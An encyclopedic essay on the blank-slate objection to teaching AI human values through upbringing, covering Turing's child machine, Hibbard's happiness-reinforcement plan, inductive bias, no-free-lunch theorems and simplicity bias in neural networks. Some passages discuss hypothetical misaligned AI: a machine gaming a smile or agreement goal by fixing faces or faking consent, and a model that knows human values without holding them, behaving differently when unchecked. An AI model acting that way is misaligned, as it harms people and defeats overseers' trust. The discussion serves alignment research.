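# The blank-slate objection to machine learning: whether an untrained system is ready to learn human values

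## The objection and the proposals it answers

The blank-slate objection concerns how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) that cares about what people care about. Since the early days of electronic computers, some researchers have proposed building a simple machine and raising it like a child. The objection is that an untrained computer contains nothing for an upbringing to work on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the argument its best-known form in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. He wrote that "the blank slate is a chimera", rejecting the idea, which he considered natural, that an unprogrammed computer is ready to learn because it is ignorant.

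In this debate, a blank slate is a learner with no built-in tendencies, so experience alone determines how it turns out. Yudkowsky objects partly that no such learner exists and partly that the word "learning" misplaces the difficulty. He thinks most of the value is in the machinery that turns an upbringing into a character, and that machinery has to come from somewhere. The word "learning" suggests instead that the value is out in the world and the job is to get it into the machine.

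### The lever and the machinery

The title comes from the plot of an old television show that Yudkowsky had only heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid asteroids. They pry a lever off its bridge and install it in their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. The plot is absurd because the machinery behind the lever is what let the alien ship pass through asteroids, and the heroes didn't take that machinery.

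Yudkowsky first applied the image to an older style of AI program, in which programmers typed in facts such as "apple is-a fruit". The word "apple" activates a human reader's mental apparatus for seeing, grasping and remembering apples, but the program contains only the word. He then made the same point about children, for whom "the lever is variable and the machinery is a background constant". Kind and cruel parents produce visibly different results, so people credit the parenting. They don't think to include the human brain among the causes, because every child has one.

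On this view, the machinery contains a large stock of conditional responses, built-in rules that produce different outcomes in different surroundings. A disposition to return kindness for kindness is one of them. The outcome need not copy the input. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages, which arise when children who hear a jumble of half-languages grow up speaking a true language, with a grammar that the adults around them did not supply. Without such rules, upbringing would not shape a mind's values, so a machine that only wants to maximise the number of paperclips would still want only that after being raised by loving parents.

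Another proposal is to install the human responses in the machine and then raise it normally. Yudkowsky thought this both foolish and backwards. It would be foolish because the human responses include sulking, testing limits and resentment at low status. It would be backwards because a response that depends on surroundings takes more machinery than an unconditional one. Fur that grows only in the cold, for example, needs a cold sensor as well as the fur. He concluded that someone who cannot program plain niceness cannot program niceness that switches on after a good childhood. The inference is sound for a programmer who has to write both by hand. It is much weaker if there is an easy way to produce conditional niceness that doesn't also produce unconditional niceness, and the essay doesn't argue that there is none.

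Readers raised some of these points immediately in the comments. One noted that restricting a program can make it more complex, since a program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. By the same reasoning, a general capacity to pick up the local morality might be simpler to specify than it looks. Another reader disputed the claim that nobody could make an AI kind by giving it nice parents, replying that you could if you also added some other things. This differs from Yudkowsky's own position mainly in emphasis.

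In the most useful exchange, the economist Robin Hanson, who had done AI research, agreed that treating a program like a human child would not be enough. He asked whether Yudkowsky would agree that the state of a grown AI will depend on the environment it grew up in. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the programmers determine how the AI depends on its environment, and that it responds at all, unlike a heap of sand, only because someone made it responsive. His objection therefore allows that upbringing matters. Hanson also thought the essay unfair to older AI researchers, who he said did not, as a group, suppose that naming a data structure "fruit" gave the program everything people know about fruit. He estimated that such mistakes had slowed the field's progress by no more than a factor of two. Yudkowsky conceded that not everyone had made the error but maintained that leading figures had.

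### From Turing's notebook to the AI preschool

The classic upbringing proposal is Alan Turing's. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a human being in written conversation. He estimated that some sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to program one by hand. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He supposed that the child's brain is "something like a notebook as one buys it from the stationer's", with rather little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets.

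The rest of Turing's proposal is more careful than that remark, and less open to the objection. He only presumed that a child's brain is like a notebook, and only hoped that it contains little mechanism. He did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would build one, try teaching it, see how well it learned, and then build another. In this process, the machine's structure corresponded to heredity and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Proudfoot (2017) quotes a simpler statement of the plan, in which Turing would start with a machine of very little capacity and apply "interference, mimicking education". This version still requires someone to find a machine on which the interference works.

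Turing also saw that reward and punishment convey little information. He defined them without reference to feelings: a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. If the teacher can communicate only through these signals, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover a poem by guessing, is hit for each wrong guess, and would be very sore by the end. The machine would therefore also need an "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language in which to take orders. He left open how much to build in. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could hold a complete system of logic, perhaps with the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. In his example of the second kind, the teacher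 says "Do your homework now" and the machine starts its homework because of how it is constructed. Yudkowsky could have used this example, with the order as the lever and the rule that turns well-established orders into actions as the machinery.

Turing wanted a competent machine, and his educational plan does not address whether the grown machine would care about anyone. Neither does the work of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and was an earlier critic of the blank-slate machine; he too was concerned with competence. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that what a child learns about the world depends on innate mental structure. In slides with the same title, McCarthy (2007) noted that people had been proposing blank-slate baby machines since 1950, and bet that such a machine would take a very long time to work out that three-dimensional objects exist.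 He proposed designing a robot child with the right "prejudices" built in.

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison rejected fixed laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a very clever machine would look for loopholes. He proposed giving machines values instead, in two steps. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's recent behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might come to favour the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore took as his model a mother's love for each of her children.

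Hibbard's machine starts with built-in values, so it is not a blank slate. Yet Yudkowsky, who later objected that it might settle for things that merely look like happy people, made the blank-slate objection to it on a mailing list in December 2002 and recommended Steven Pinker's book *The Blank Slate*. Hibbard (2002) answered that he had been to Pinker's lecture and had drawn much of his view of human selfishness from another of Pinker's books. The two men disagreed about how much has to be built in. Yudkowsky (2002) held that humans owe their moral complexity to very specific evolutionary pressures, and that a designer has to transfer this complexity because it is "not emergent just from reinforcement". Hibbard thought a small core would be enough. He wrote that human ethics grows out of built-in emotions modified by social life, and that a machine whose built-in value was human happiness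 would also develop an ethics through its dealings with people.

Researchers kept proposing to teach AI systems good values. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj and Ben Goertzel, who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability), asked in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* how people should treat early systems to instil good principles in them. In *AGI Preschool*, published the year after Yudkowsky's essay, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) described virtual settings, loosely modelled on real preschools, for teaching and testing young systems. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) proposed that human players teach an AI inside a game world by rewarding and reproaching it and explaining why. But they conceded a good part of Yudkowsky's case by also recommending an explicit hierarchy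 of designed goals that departs from the human pattern. They reasoned that human empathy has roots in an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a game character never has.

*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) later gave the purest version of the proposal, arguing that any practical AGI will begin in a harmless, baby-like state and that "our best hope" for safety is to educate it properly. It reasons that nobody can predict how an adaptive system will behave in the long run in an unknown environment, even with its full source code, so whether the system becomes a good citizen will depend largely on upbringing, as it does with humans. If design does not settle how the system turns out, upbringing must matter, as Yudkowsky had already granted Hanson. But it does not follow that a good upbringing would have good effects on a system of any design, and the comparison with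 humans assumes the point in dispute.

### The five premises

Yudkowsky did not lay his argument out in steps. Spelled out, it comes to this:

1. Every learner needs assumptions to get from data to conclusions. Any finite set of observations fits many generalisations equally well, and something in the learner has to favour one of them. The name for that something is inductive bias.
2. What a learner takes from its surroundings depends on its own structure. Yudkowsky invites the reader to try raising a fish as a Mormon.
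3. Humans acquire human values with the help of structure that evolution supplied.
4. An AI lacks such structure unless something puts it there.
5. Putting it there is a major part of the problem, so "let it learn" is no solution.

These are very different kinds of claims. The one about assumptions is close to a logical point, and mathematicians can prove versions of it. The one about humans is a question for psychologists who study infants, and the words "with the help of" leave open whether evolution supplied a few simple drives or something much more elaborate. The fourth is nearly true by definition, so the only interesting question is what might count as the "something". The last is an engineering judgement that can go out of date.

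The objection as a whole can also be read in two ways. On the weak reading, what a learner becomes through training reflects what it was like beforehand. Hardly anyone disputes this. Spelke (2009), a developmental psychologist, writes that any learning mechanism requires unlearned abilities for detecting and analysing inputs and for drawing inferences. Marcus (2018) counts John Locke and, more recently, Elizabeth Bates and Jeff Elman as holding something close to the blank-slate view, but says that virtually all modern observers accept that genes and experience work together. Turing, Hibbard and Goertzel could all have accepted the weak reading.

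On the strong reading, somebody must deliberately design the right structure for values. The essay supports this reading too. If you want the AI's character to depend on its upbringing, Yudkowsky writes, that dependence is "a fact you would have to deliberately choose about the design". But the strong reading does not follow from the weak one. Evolution is the obvious counterexample, since it produced the human machinery without a designer, though it took a very long time and nobody was aiming at the result. Turing's experimenter, trying one child machine after another, would be selecting a structure without having to design it. A learner might also pick up the structure it needs from an earlier stage of its own training. All three cases are consistent with a more modest claim, that the structure has to be there and that people relying on it should have some reason to think it is. Much of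 the disagreement about the objection arises because one side defends the weak reading while the other attacks the strong one.

### How engineers train a network now

In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured programmers coding an AI's emotional responses "line by line". One commenter objected that programs routinely do things nobody explicitly coded. Another defended him, saying he meant only that there is no reason to expect humanlike drives to arise on their own. Either way, his picture does not fit the AI systems that companies build today, which bears directly on the fourth premise.

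A neural network is a very long formula containing a huge number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. To train the network, a program repeatedly feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. After enormous numbers of repetitions, the network does the task well. Engineers write the formula's general shape, the measure of error and the updating rule, but they don't write the rules by which the finished network operates, and those are hard to read off the weights. Turing half expected this, remarking that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside.

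The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, explains that the text is fed in as tokens, short chunks often only a few characters long, and that by the end the model can predict the most likely next word. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The error is about 4.6 if that probability was 1%, and about 0.7 if it was 50%. To reduce this error across a vast amount of writing, the network needs grammar, many facts, and a working sense of how people argue, grieve, apologise and lie, because all of these affect which word comes next. The resulting network, called the base model, will continue almost any document in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it.

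Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using examples and feedback. In the best-known method, learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is similar to Hibbard's 2001 plan to train a recogniser of human reactions and then use its output to reinforce a more capable machine. Because the score is a prediction of what the raters would choose, it reproduces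 their mistakes and also contains prediction errors.

Turing's point about narrow channels helps explain why pretraining comes first. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, which is too little to teach a network English, let alone ethics. Pretraining is the wide, "unemotional" channel. By the time anything resembling an upbringing begins, the network has already absorbed a large share of what people have written, including a great deal about right and wrong. Anthropic describes the character it wants its model to have in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and says there that it expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training.

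The fourth premise therefore needs reconsidering, because these networks have acquired structure that nobody crafted line by line. The strong reading in its 2008 form did not allow for that. It is less clear whether this is the right structure, since pretraining rewards only correct prediction.

### Knowing values and holding them

Knowing people's values here means being able to predict what they care about, while holding those values means being motivated by them when acting. Humans often do both, but a person can do one without the other. A good con artist knows what a lonely widower hopes for and what would make him suspicious, and uses that knowledge to empty his bank account.

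Pretraining gives a network a lot of knowledge about human values, since it would predict people's writing badly without knowing what they care about. It does not obviously make the network hold those values. A base model will continue a swindler's letters as easily as a saint's, and it is not clear that it has any values of its own, or that the question makes sense before post-training has given it a settled way of behaving. Yudkowsky did not distinguish between knowing human values and holding them in his essay, and he had little need to, because in 2008 no machine came close to knowing them in any detail. His 2025 restatement of the objection depends on this distinction.

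The distinction is hard to test because a language model acts mostly by producing text, so its answer to a moral question both shows what it knows and is itself a small action. A model that cares about not deceiving people will say that it is wrong to deceive a customer, but so will a model that has merely learned which answer raters prefer. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what a model does when honesty would get in the way of finishing a job, or when it has reason to think that nobody will check.

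## Why a learner with no assumptions learns nothing

The first premise, that every learner needs assumptions to get from data to conclusions, is older than computers. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic doesn't, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. Experience doesn't either, because concluding that the expectation will keep working since it has worked so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought that people draw such conclusions out of habit. Machine learning raises the more practical question of what a program has to contain before it can draw them at all.

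### Eight cases and four rules

In a short report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias cannot classify any case it has not already seen. The report gave the field its notion of bias, which researchers now call inductive bias.

Suppose a learner has to work out when it is all right to take something that belongs to someone else. Three yes/no features describe each case: whether the owner has agreed, whether anyone is watching, and whether the thing is expensive. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A rule labels each case either "fine" or "wrong", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A teacher labels the four cases in which someone is watching and the two unwatched cases in which the owner has agreed. The label is "fine" if the owner has agreed and "wrong" if not. That leaves two cases unlabeled,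 those in which the owner hasn't agreed and nobody is watching.

Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so six labels cut 256 rules to 4. These four all match the six labels and differ only in how they label unwatched thefts.

| Rule that fits all six labels | Cheap thing, unwatched theft | Expensive thing, unwatched theft | Right answers from guessing "wrong" twice | Right answers from guessing "fine" twice |
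|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take without consent | wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Unwatched, cheap things are off limits | wrong | fine | 1 | 1 |
| Unwatched, expensive things are off limits | fine | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Don't get caught | fine | fine | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Mixed guesses also average one right answer out of two. Nothing in the six labels favours the consent rule over "don't get caught". Most people would still pick the consent rule without hesitating, because they already think that being seen makes no difference to whether something is theft.

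More labelled cases don't help an unbiased learner predict the unseen ones. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that if there are n possible cases, k possible answers and m labelled cases, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the labels, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible answer to any particular unseen case. In the example, four rules fit the labels, and two give each answer. Extra labels reduce the number of rules that fit, but those rules still split evenly on every unseen case, so the learner can only memorise the labels it has been given.

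### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published the best-known theorem of this kind, called a "no free lunch" theorem. It shows that every learner's accuracy on unseen cases, averaged over all possible yes/no classification problems, is exactly 50 per cent. By this measure, a modern neural network does no better than a coin flip or a program that always picks the answer it considers less likely.

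The average gives every possible labelling of the cases equal weight. Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf's textbook chapter *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies this as the crucial step and notes that it amounts to a uniform prior, which treats all the possibilities as equally probable before any data arrive. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) show how severe this condition is in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Someone who assumes that all sequences are equally likely must give 0 and 1 the same chance of coming next, even after seeing a million 1s in a row. In a world like that, what you have seen has no bearing on what you haven't, so nobody can learn.

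Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible rule. One list gives the probability of each rule in the world, and the other describes the learner. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives the learner's expected performance. If the world in the example follows the consent rule with probability 0.7 and each of the other three rules with probability 0.1, a learner that guesses "wrong" for both unwatched thefts can expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6 right answers out of 2. A learner that guesses "fine" for both can expect 0.4. Whether a bias is good or bad therefore depends on the problems the learner meets.

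Ebtekar and colleagues show that earlier problems or evolution can give a learner a suitable bias only if the process that supplies it is already biased. They imagine a population of creatures, each wired to turn any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Every day the creatures face one number, and only those that give back the same number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible wiring in equal proportions, the survivors will do no better than chance on a new number on the fourth day, because their responses to it will still be spread evenly across the range.

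Real evolution presumably had a better start. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules can fall into arrangements that compute simple functions, so simple functions would have been more common than complicated ones from the beginning. This supports the first premise, since even natural selection needs a bias to work. But it also counts against the strong reading of Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody designed that original bias.

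### The assumptions in an untrained network

An untrained neural network has many assumptions built in, even though its random weights make it look like a blank slate. The first of these come from its architecture, the general shape of the formula. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture, so whatever it learns about edges in one corner carries over to the others. The designer has in effect assumed that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

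Less conspicuous choices matter too, such as the activation function, a fixed curve that each unit in a network applies to the sum of its inputs. The usual one, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that ReLU is a main source of simplicity bias, the preference for generalisations that have short descriptions.

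The random starting weights have a bias of their own. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured and then altered this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used a larger version of the example above, with seven yes/no features, which gives 128 cases and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which rule the untrained network computed each time. Simple rules came up far more often than complicated ones.

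They then trained networks on 64 of the cases and tested them on the other 64. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picked at random among the rules fitting the training cases. It scored at chance, as Mitchell's argument implies. Networks with ordinary starting weights did well on simple rules. When they spread the starting weights eight times as widely, the simplicity bias weakened and the networks did significantly worse on simple rules. All the networks did badly on very complicated rules.

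Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by counting rules. The number of rules that take K bits to describe grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complicated rules vastly outnumber simple ones. With ordinary starting weights, the probability of each rule shrinks at about the same rate, as 2⁻ᴷ, and the two effects cancel. With the wider spread, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but there were so many complicated rules that together they far outweighed the simple ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), reported a similar decline on standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers could not calculate all the quantities for those images, so the explanation there rests partly on analogy with the smaller problem.

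When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, the training procedure adds a further bias by determining which one the system ends up with. In simple linear models, the standard procedure provably ends at the fit with the smallest weights. Engineers often also add a penalty on large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents this ordinary penalty as a very strong prior in favour of short programs.

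There is some dispute about how much the training procedure contributes to a network's bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers, instead of training networks in the usual way, drew random weights until one set fit the data. These networks performed about as well on new data as trained ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes such results to simplicity bias, because settings that generalise well take up much of the space from which the weights are drawn. If that is right, most of the bias is in place before training begins.

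Finally, people choose the data and decide how to encode them. Teney and colleagues had networks identify the same images of handwritten digits in two ways, by choosing among ten classes and by producing the digit as a number. The numerical version was clearly harder for the networks. Encoding can also make a rule impossible to learn. In the example about taking things, the designer might not record whether anyone is watching. Only four cases then remain, the teacher has labelled all of them, and the rule "don't get caught" can't be expressed. The designer has, perhaps unknowingly, made the learner treat being watched as irrelevant.

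### Real data and short descriptions

Goldblum and colleagues accept Wolpert's theorem but think it has almost no bearing on practice. They argue that real problems are a tiny and unusual subset of the problems Wolpert averaged over. If most real problems share some structure, a single bias suited to that structure will work for most of them.

Kolmogorov complexity measures the structure in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A million 1s have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list of results will output them. Most possible data resemble the coin tosses, because there are far more possible strings than short programs to output them. Fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description at least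 20 bits shorter than itself.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. The same method compressed a randomly shuffled version only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from order in the text. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as far as the real reviews begins with more than a billion zeros after the decimal point.

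They then looked for a matching bias in networks. In one experiment they turned records from tables, on subjects such as clicks on advertisements and flight delays, into small pictures with one pixel for each feature, and trained a convolutional network to classify them. The architecture was unsuited to the task because neighbouring pixels in such a picture are unrelated. The networks performed well anyway, and how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance. So a network can still learn well with an unsuitable special-purpose bias if it also has a suitable general one.

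Another experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, with random, untrained weights. Goldblum and colleagues generated a million sequences of ten binary symbols, drawing new weights for each, and measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences appeared exponentially more often than complicated ones. The untrained networks also predicted the next symbol better than chance when the sequence was simple, but their accuracy averaged over all possible sequences was exactly 50 per cent, as Wolpert's theorem implies.

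The effect is small, however. For sequences of 100 symbols, the average complexity was 98.36 for coin tosses, 98.00 for untrained networks, and between 46 and 61 for GPT-2 models trained on text. With 100,000 sequences from each source, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 98.36 and 98.00, but training on text evidently contributed far more to the models' tendency to repeat than the architecture did. An untrained network's output is also only indirect evidence of how the network will generalise once it has data. The experiment by Mingard and colleagues is better evidence because they changed the starting bias and measured how this affected performance after training.

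### What a short rule guarantees

Simplicity bias would be of little interest if simple rules were no more reliable than complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard result that connects the two:

R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R is a rule's error rate on new cases, R̂ is its error rate on the training cases, n is the number of training cases, and K is the length of the rule's shortest description in bits. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

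For a single rule fixed before anyone looks at the data, the probability that R exceeds R̂ by more than a margin ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner picks its rule after looking at the data, from an enormous number of candidates, and some bad rules will look good by luck. To account for this, we divide δ, the total probability allowed for such bad luck, among all the rules, giving a rule of K bits the share δ × 2⁻ᴷ. These shares add up to at most δ if no rule's description is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. Longer rules have smaller shares, so they need wider margins.

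With 100,000 training cases and δ = 0.01, the expression under the root for a rule of 1,000 bits is (693 + 4.6)/200,000, or about 0.0035, so the error rate on new cases is at most about 6 percentage points above the rate in training. The margin is about 19 points for a rule of 10,000 bits and 59 points for one of 100,000 bits. A 59-point margin is useless for a yes/no question, because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

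The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the network, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses to a small file. Wilson cites a network with millions of weights, trained to sort photographs into ten classes. The bound guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that its error rate is at most 16.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing.

The inequality holds whether or not the world is simple, but it does not ensure that a short rule will fit the data. If the labels are random, short rules have high error rates in training and the guarantee is worthless. The inequality also assumes that the training cases are independent and that new cases come from the same source. In the theft example, if unwatched thefts never appear in that source, the consent rule and "don't get caught" both have an error rate of zero, and the inequality does not distinguish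 between them. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives this kind of situation as a reason to want systems with an inductive bias towards human values, since a very capable system would probably face circumstances unlike those it trained on.

### Simple in which language?

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers of science Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) criticize the use of simplicity in these explanations. They point out that classical learning theory has theorems about whole classes of rules, which show that if a learner chooses from a limited class, its training error is a good guide to its error on new cases. Modern networks can fit almost anything, including photographs with random labels, so those theorems don't explain their success. Newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual rule a network learns, but Sterkenburg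 and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about individual rules.

The inequality above works with any way of assigning lengths to rules, but it gives a useful margin only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language. Anyone could devise a language in which "don't get caught" takes one bit and "never take without consent" takes a thousand. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That length is negligible for very long data, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between two short rules.

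Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that real data are compressible in ordinary languages, but concede that nobody can prove mathematically that this will hold for all data. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask what the data's complexity is low relative to, and why. They note that an appeal to past success would be circular, for the reason Hume gave.

Their own proposal is to measure simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They start from Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They give this method access to a store of existing information, so that a program can refer to anything in the store briefly. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for instance, but the words "text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has a copy. They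 prove that another method can predict substantially better than this one only if its own code contains further information about the data. This does not guarantee that the predictions will come true, only that no realistic alternative would have done much better. Hume asked for a stronger guarantee, but there may not be one.

On this account, what counts as simple for a network can change as it learns, since the store may include a trained network's weights. "Never take without consent" is a long rule for a machine that has to construct ownership and agreement out of pixels, but it could be very short for a network that has already learned what those words mean from human writing.

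Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that people may also help to put simple patterns into data before a machine sees it, by deciding what to measure, sorting things into categories and tidying up the results. This is a reasonable suggestion for curated collections of photographs, but the researchers acknowledge that it explains less about text from the internet, which companies gather with little preparation.

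### One bias for many problems

People have often used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Wilson thinks this confuses bias with restriction. A designer can leave every rule available and merely penalise the complicated ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. He illustrates this by fitting curves to data, where a curve with few bends misses complicated patterns and one with many bends fits the noise in a small sample. Wilson took a formula that allowed many bends and added a penalty that grew with the complexity of each term. On three problems of differing complexity, the penalised formula did as well as or better than both a simple formula and the unpenalised complicated one, whatever the amount of data.

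Goldblum and colleagues did something similar with two image networks. The small network scored 93.8 per cent on a modest collection of photographs and 69.8 per cent on a very large one, while the large network scored 72.0 and 81.1 per cent. They combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the large network, and the combination scored 93.9 and 81.1 per cent. On a third collection, the combination scored about three points below the small network, but it removed the need to choose a different learner for each amount of data.

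Teney and colleagues found the limits of this approach by letting the activation function adapt to the problem. An outer round of training adjusted the curve so that networks using it would do better on new data. For classifying images, this training produced a curve very close to those engineers already use, so the usual simplicity bias seems nearly ideal there. For tables of records, predicting numerical values and some arithmetical tasks, it found curves that produced more complicated functions and better results. On 16 tables, ordinary networks had generally done worse than decision trees, an older method that puts each record through a series of tests, and the new curves closed the gap.

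This is consistent with the success of the convolutional networks on tables of records, because the two experiments set different standards. Goldblum and colleagues asked whether a generic bias is enough to learn something worthwhile, while Teney and colleagues asked whether it is the best one available. Mingard and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining why networks generalise at all from explaining how to make a good one better. They expect that much of the progress in large language models comes from biases other than simplicity.

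The first premise holds, and neural networks are no exception, because their architecture, starting weights, training and data already favour some generalisations over others. But the premise doesn't require a separate bias for each subject. One rough preference for short descriptions helps with a surprisingly wide range of subjects, though researchers still disagree about how much built-in knowledge scale can replace. The strong reading of the objection needs the further claim that a generic bias isn't enough to learn values. There is some reason to suspect this, since simplicity alone cannot identify what people value from the way they behave. However, that is a fact about values, and it doesn't follow from the general need for assumptions.

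## Why observed behaviour does not settle what people value

A preference for short descriptions helps a learner when it can eventually find out whether its guesses were right. Guesses about what someone values are harder to check. The learner can use examples that people have labelled or watch what people do, but either way it has to decide what the labels or behaviour are evidence of.

### Smiles and happiness

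*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses labelled examples through Hibbard's plan for a machine trained to recognise and promote human happiness. Yudkowsky had said earlier that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which a tiny smiley face would not fool. He thought it unfair to assume that his machine would be too crude to make distinctions that people find trivial.

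Yudkowsky answered that a machine can notice that something is different without knowing whether a concept should include it. Suppose the training pictures include three smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". Later the machine comes across a fourth smile, a galaxy and a molecular smiley face. A concept that includes the smiley face fits the training labels as well as one that excludes it. People exclude it at once because they know what they want the concept for, but the pictures don't contain that information.

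He illustrated the danger with a story that he had never traced and that may be untrue. Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

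A further difficulty with values is that people sometimes decide where a concept ends only when a new case forces them to. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine could not learn whether ending her life support was murder from labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case did not influence the labels.

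Hibbard has turned out to be right about accuracy, since present-day AI models easily tell a smiley face from a happy person. But Yudkowsky also objected that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be the wrong goal. A weak machine with that goal would seem to work, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then produce things that resemble people agreeing.

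### Working backwards from choices

Engineers can let a machine watch what people do instead of collecting labels. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get a high total score from a reward function, a rule that scores its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how economists independently developed very similar methods, partly to predict how people would respond to a new tax or regulation. The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

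These methods assume that people choose well, or nearly so. A common version assumes people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of a person taking an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total reward they can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option.

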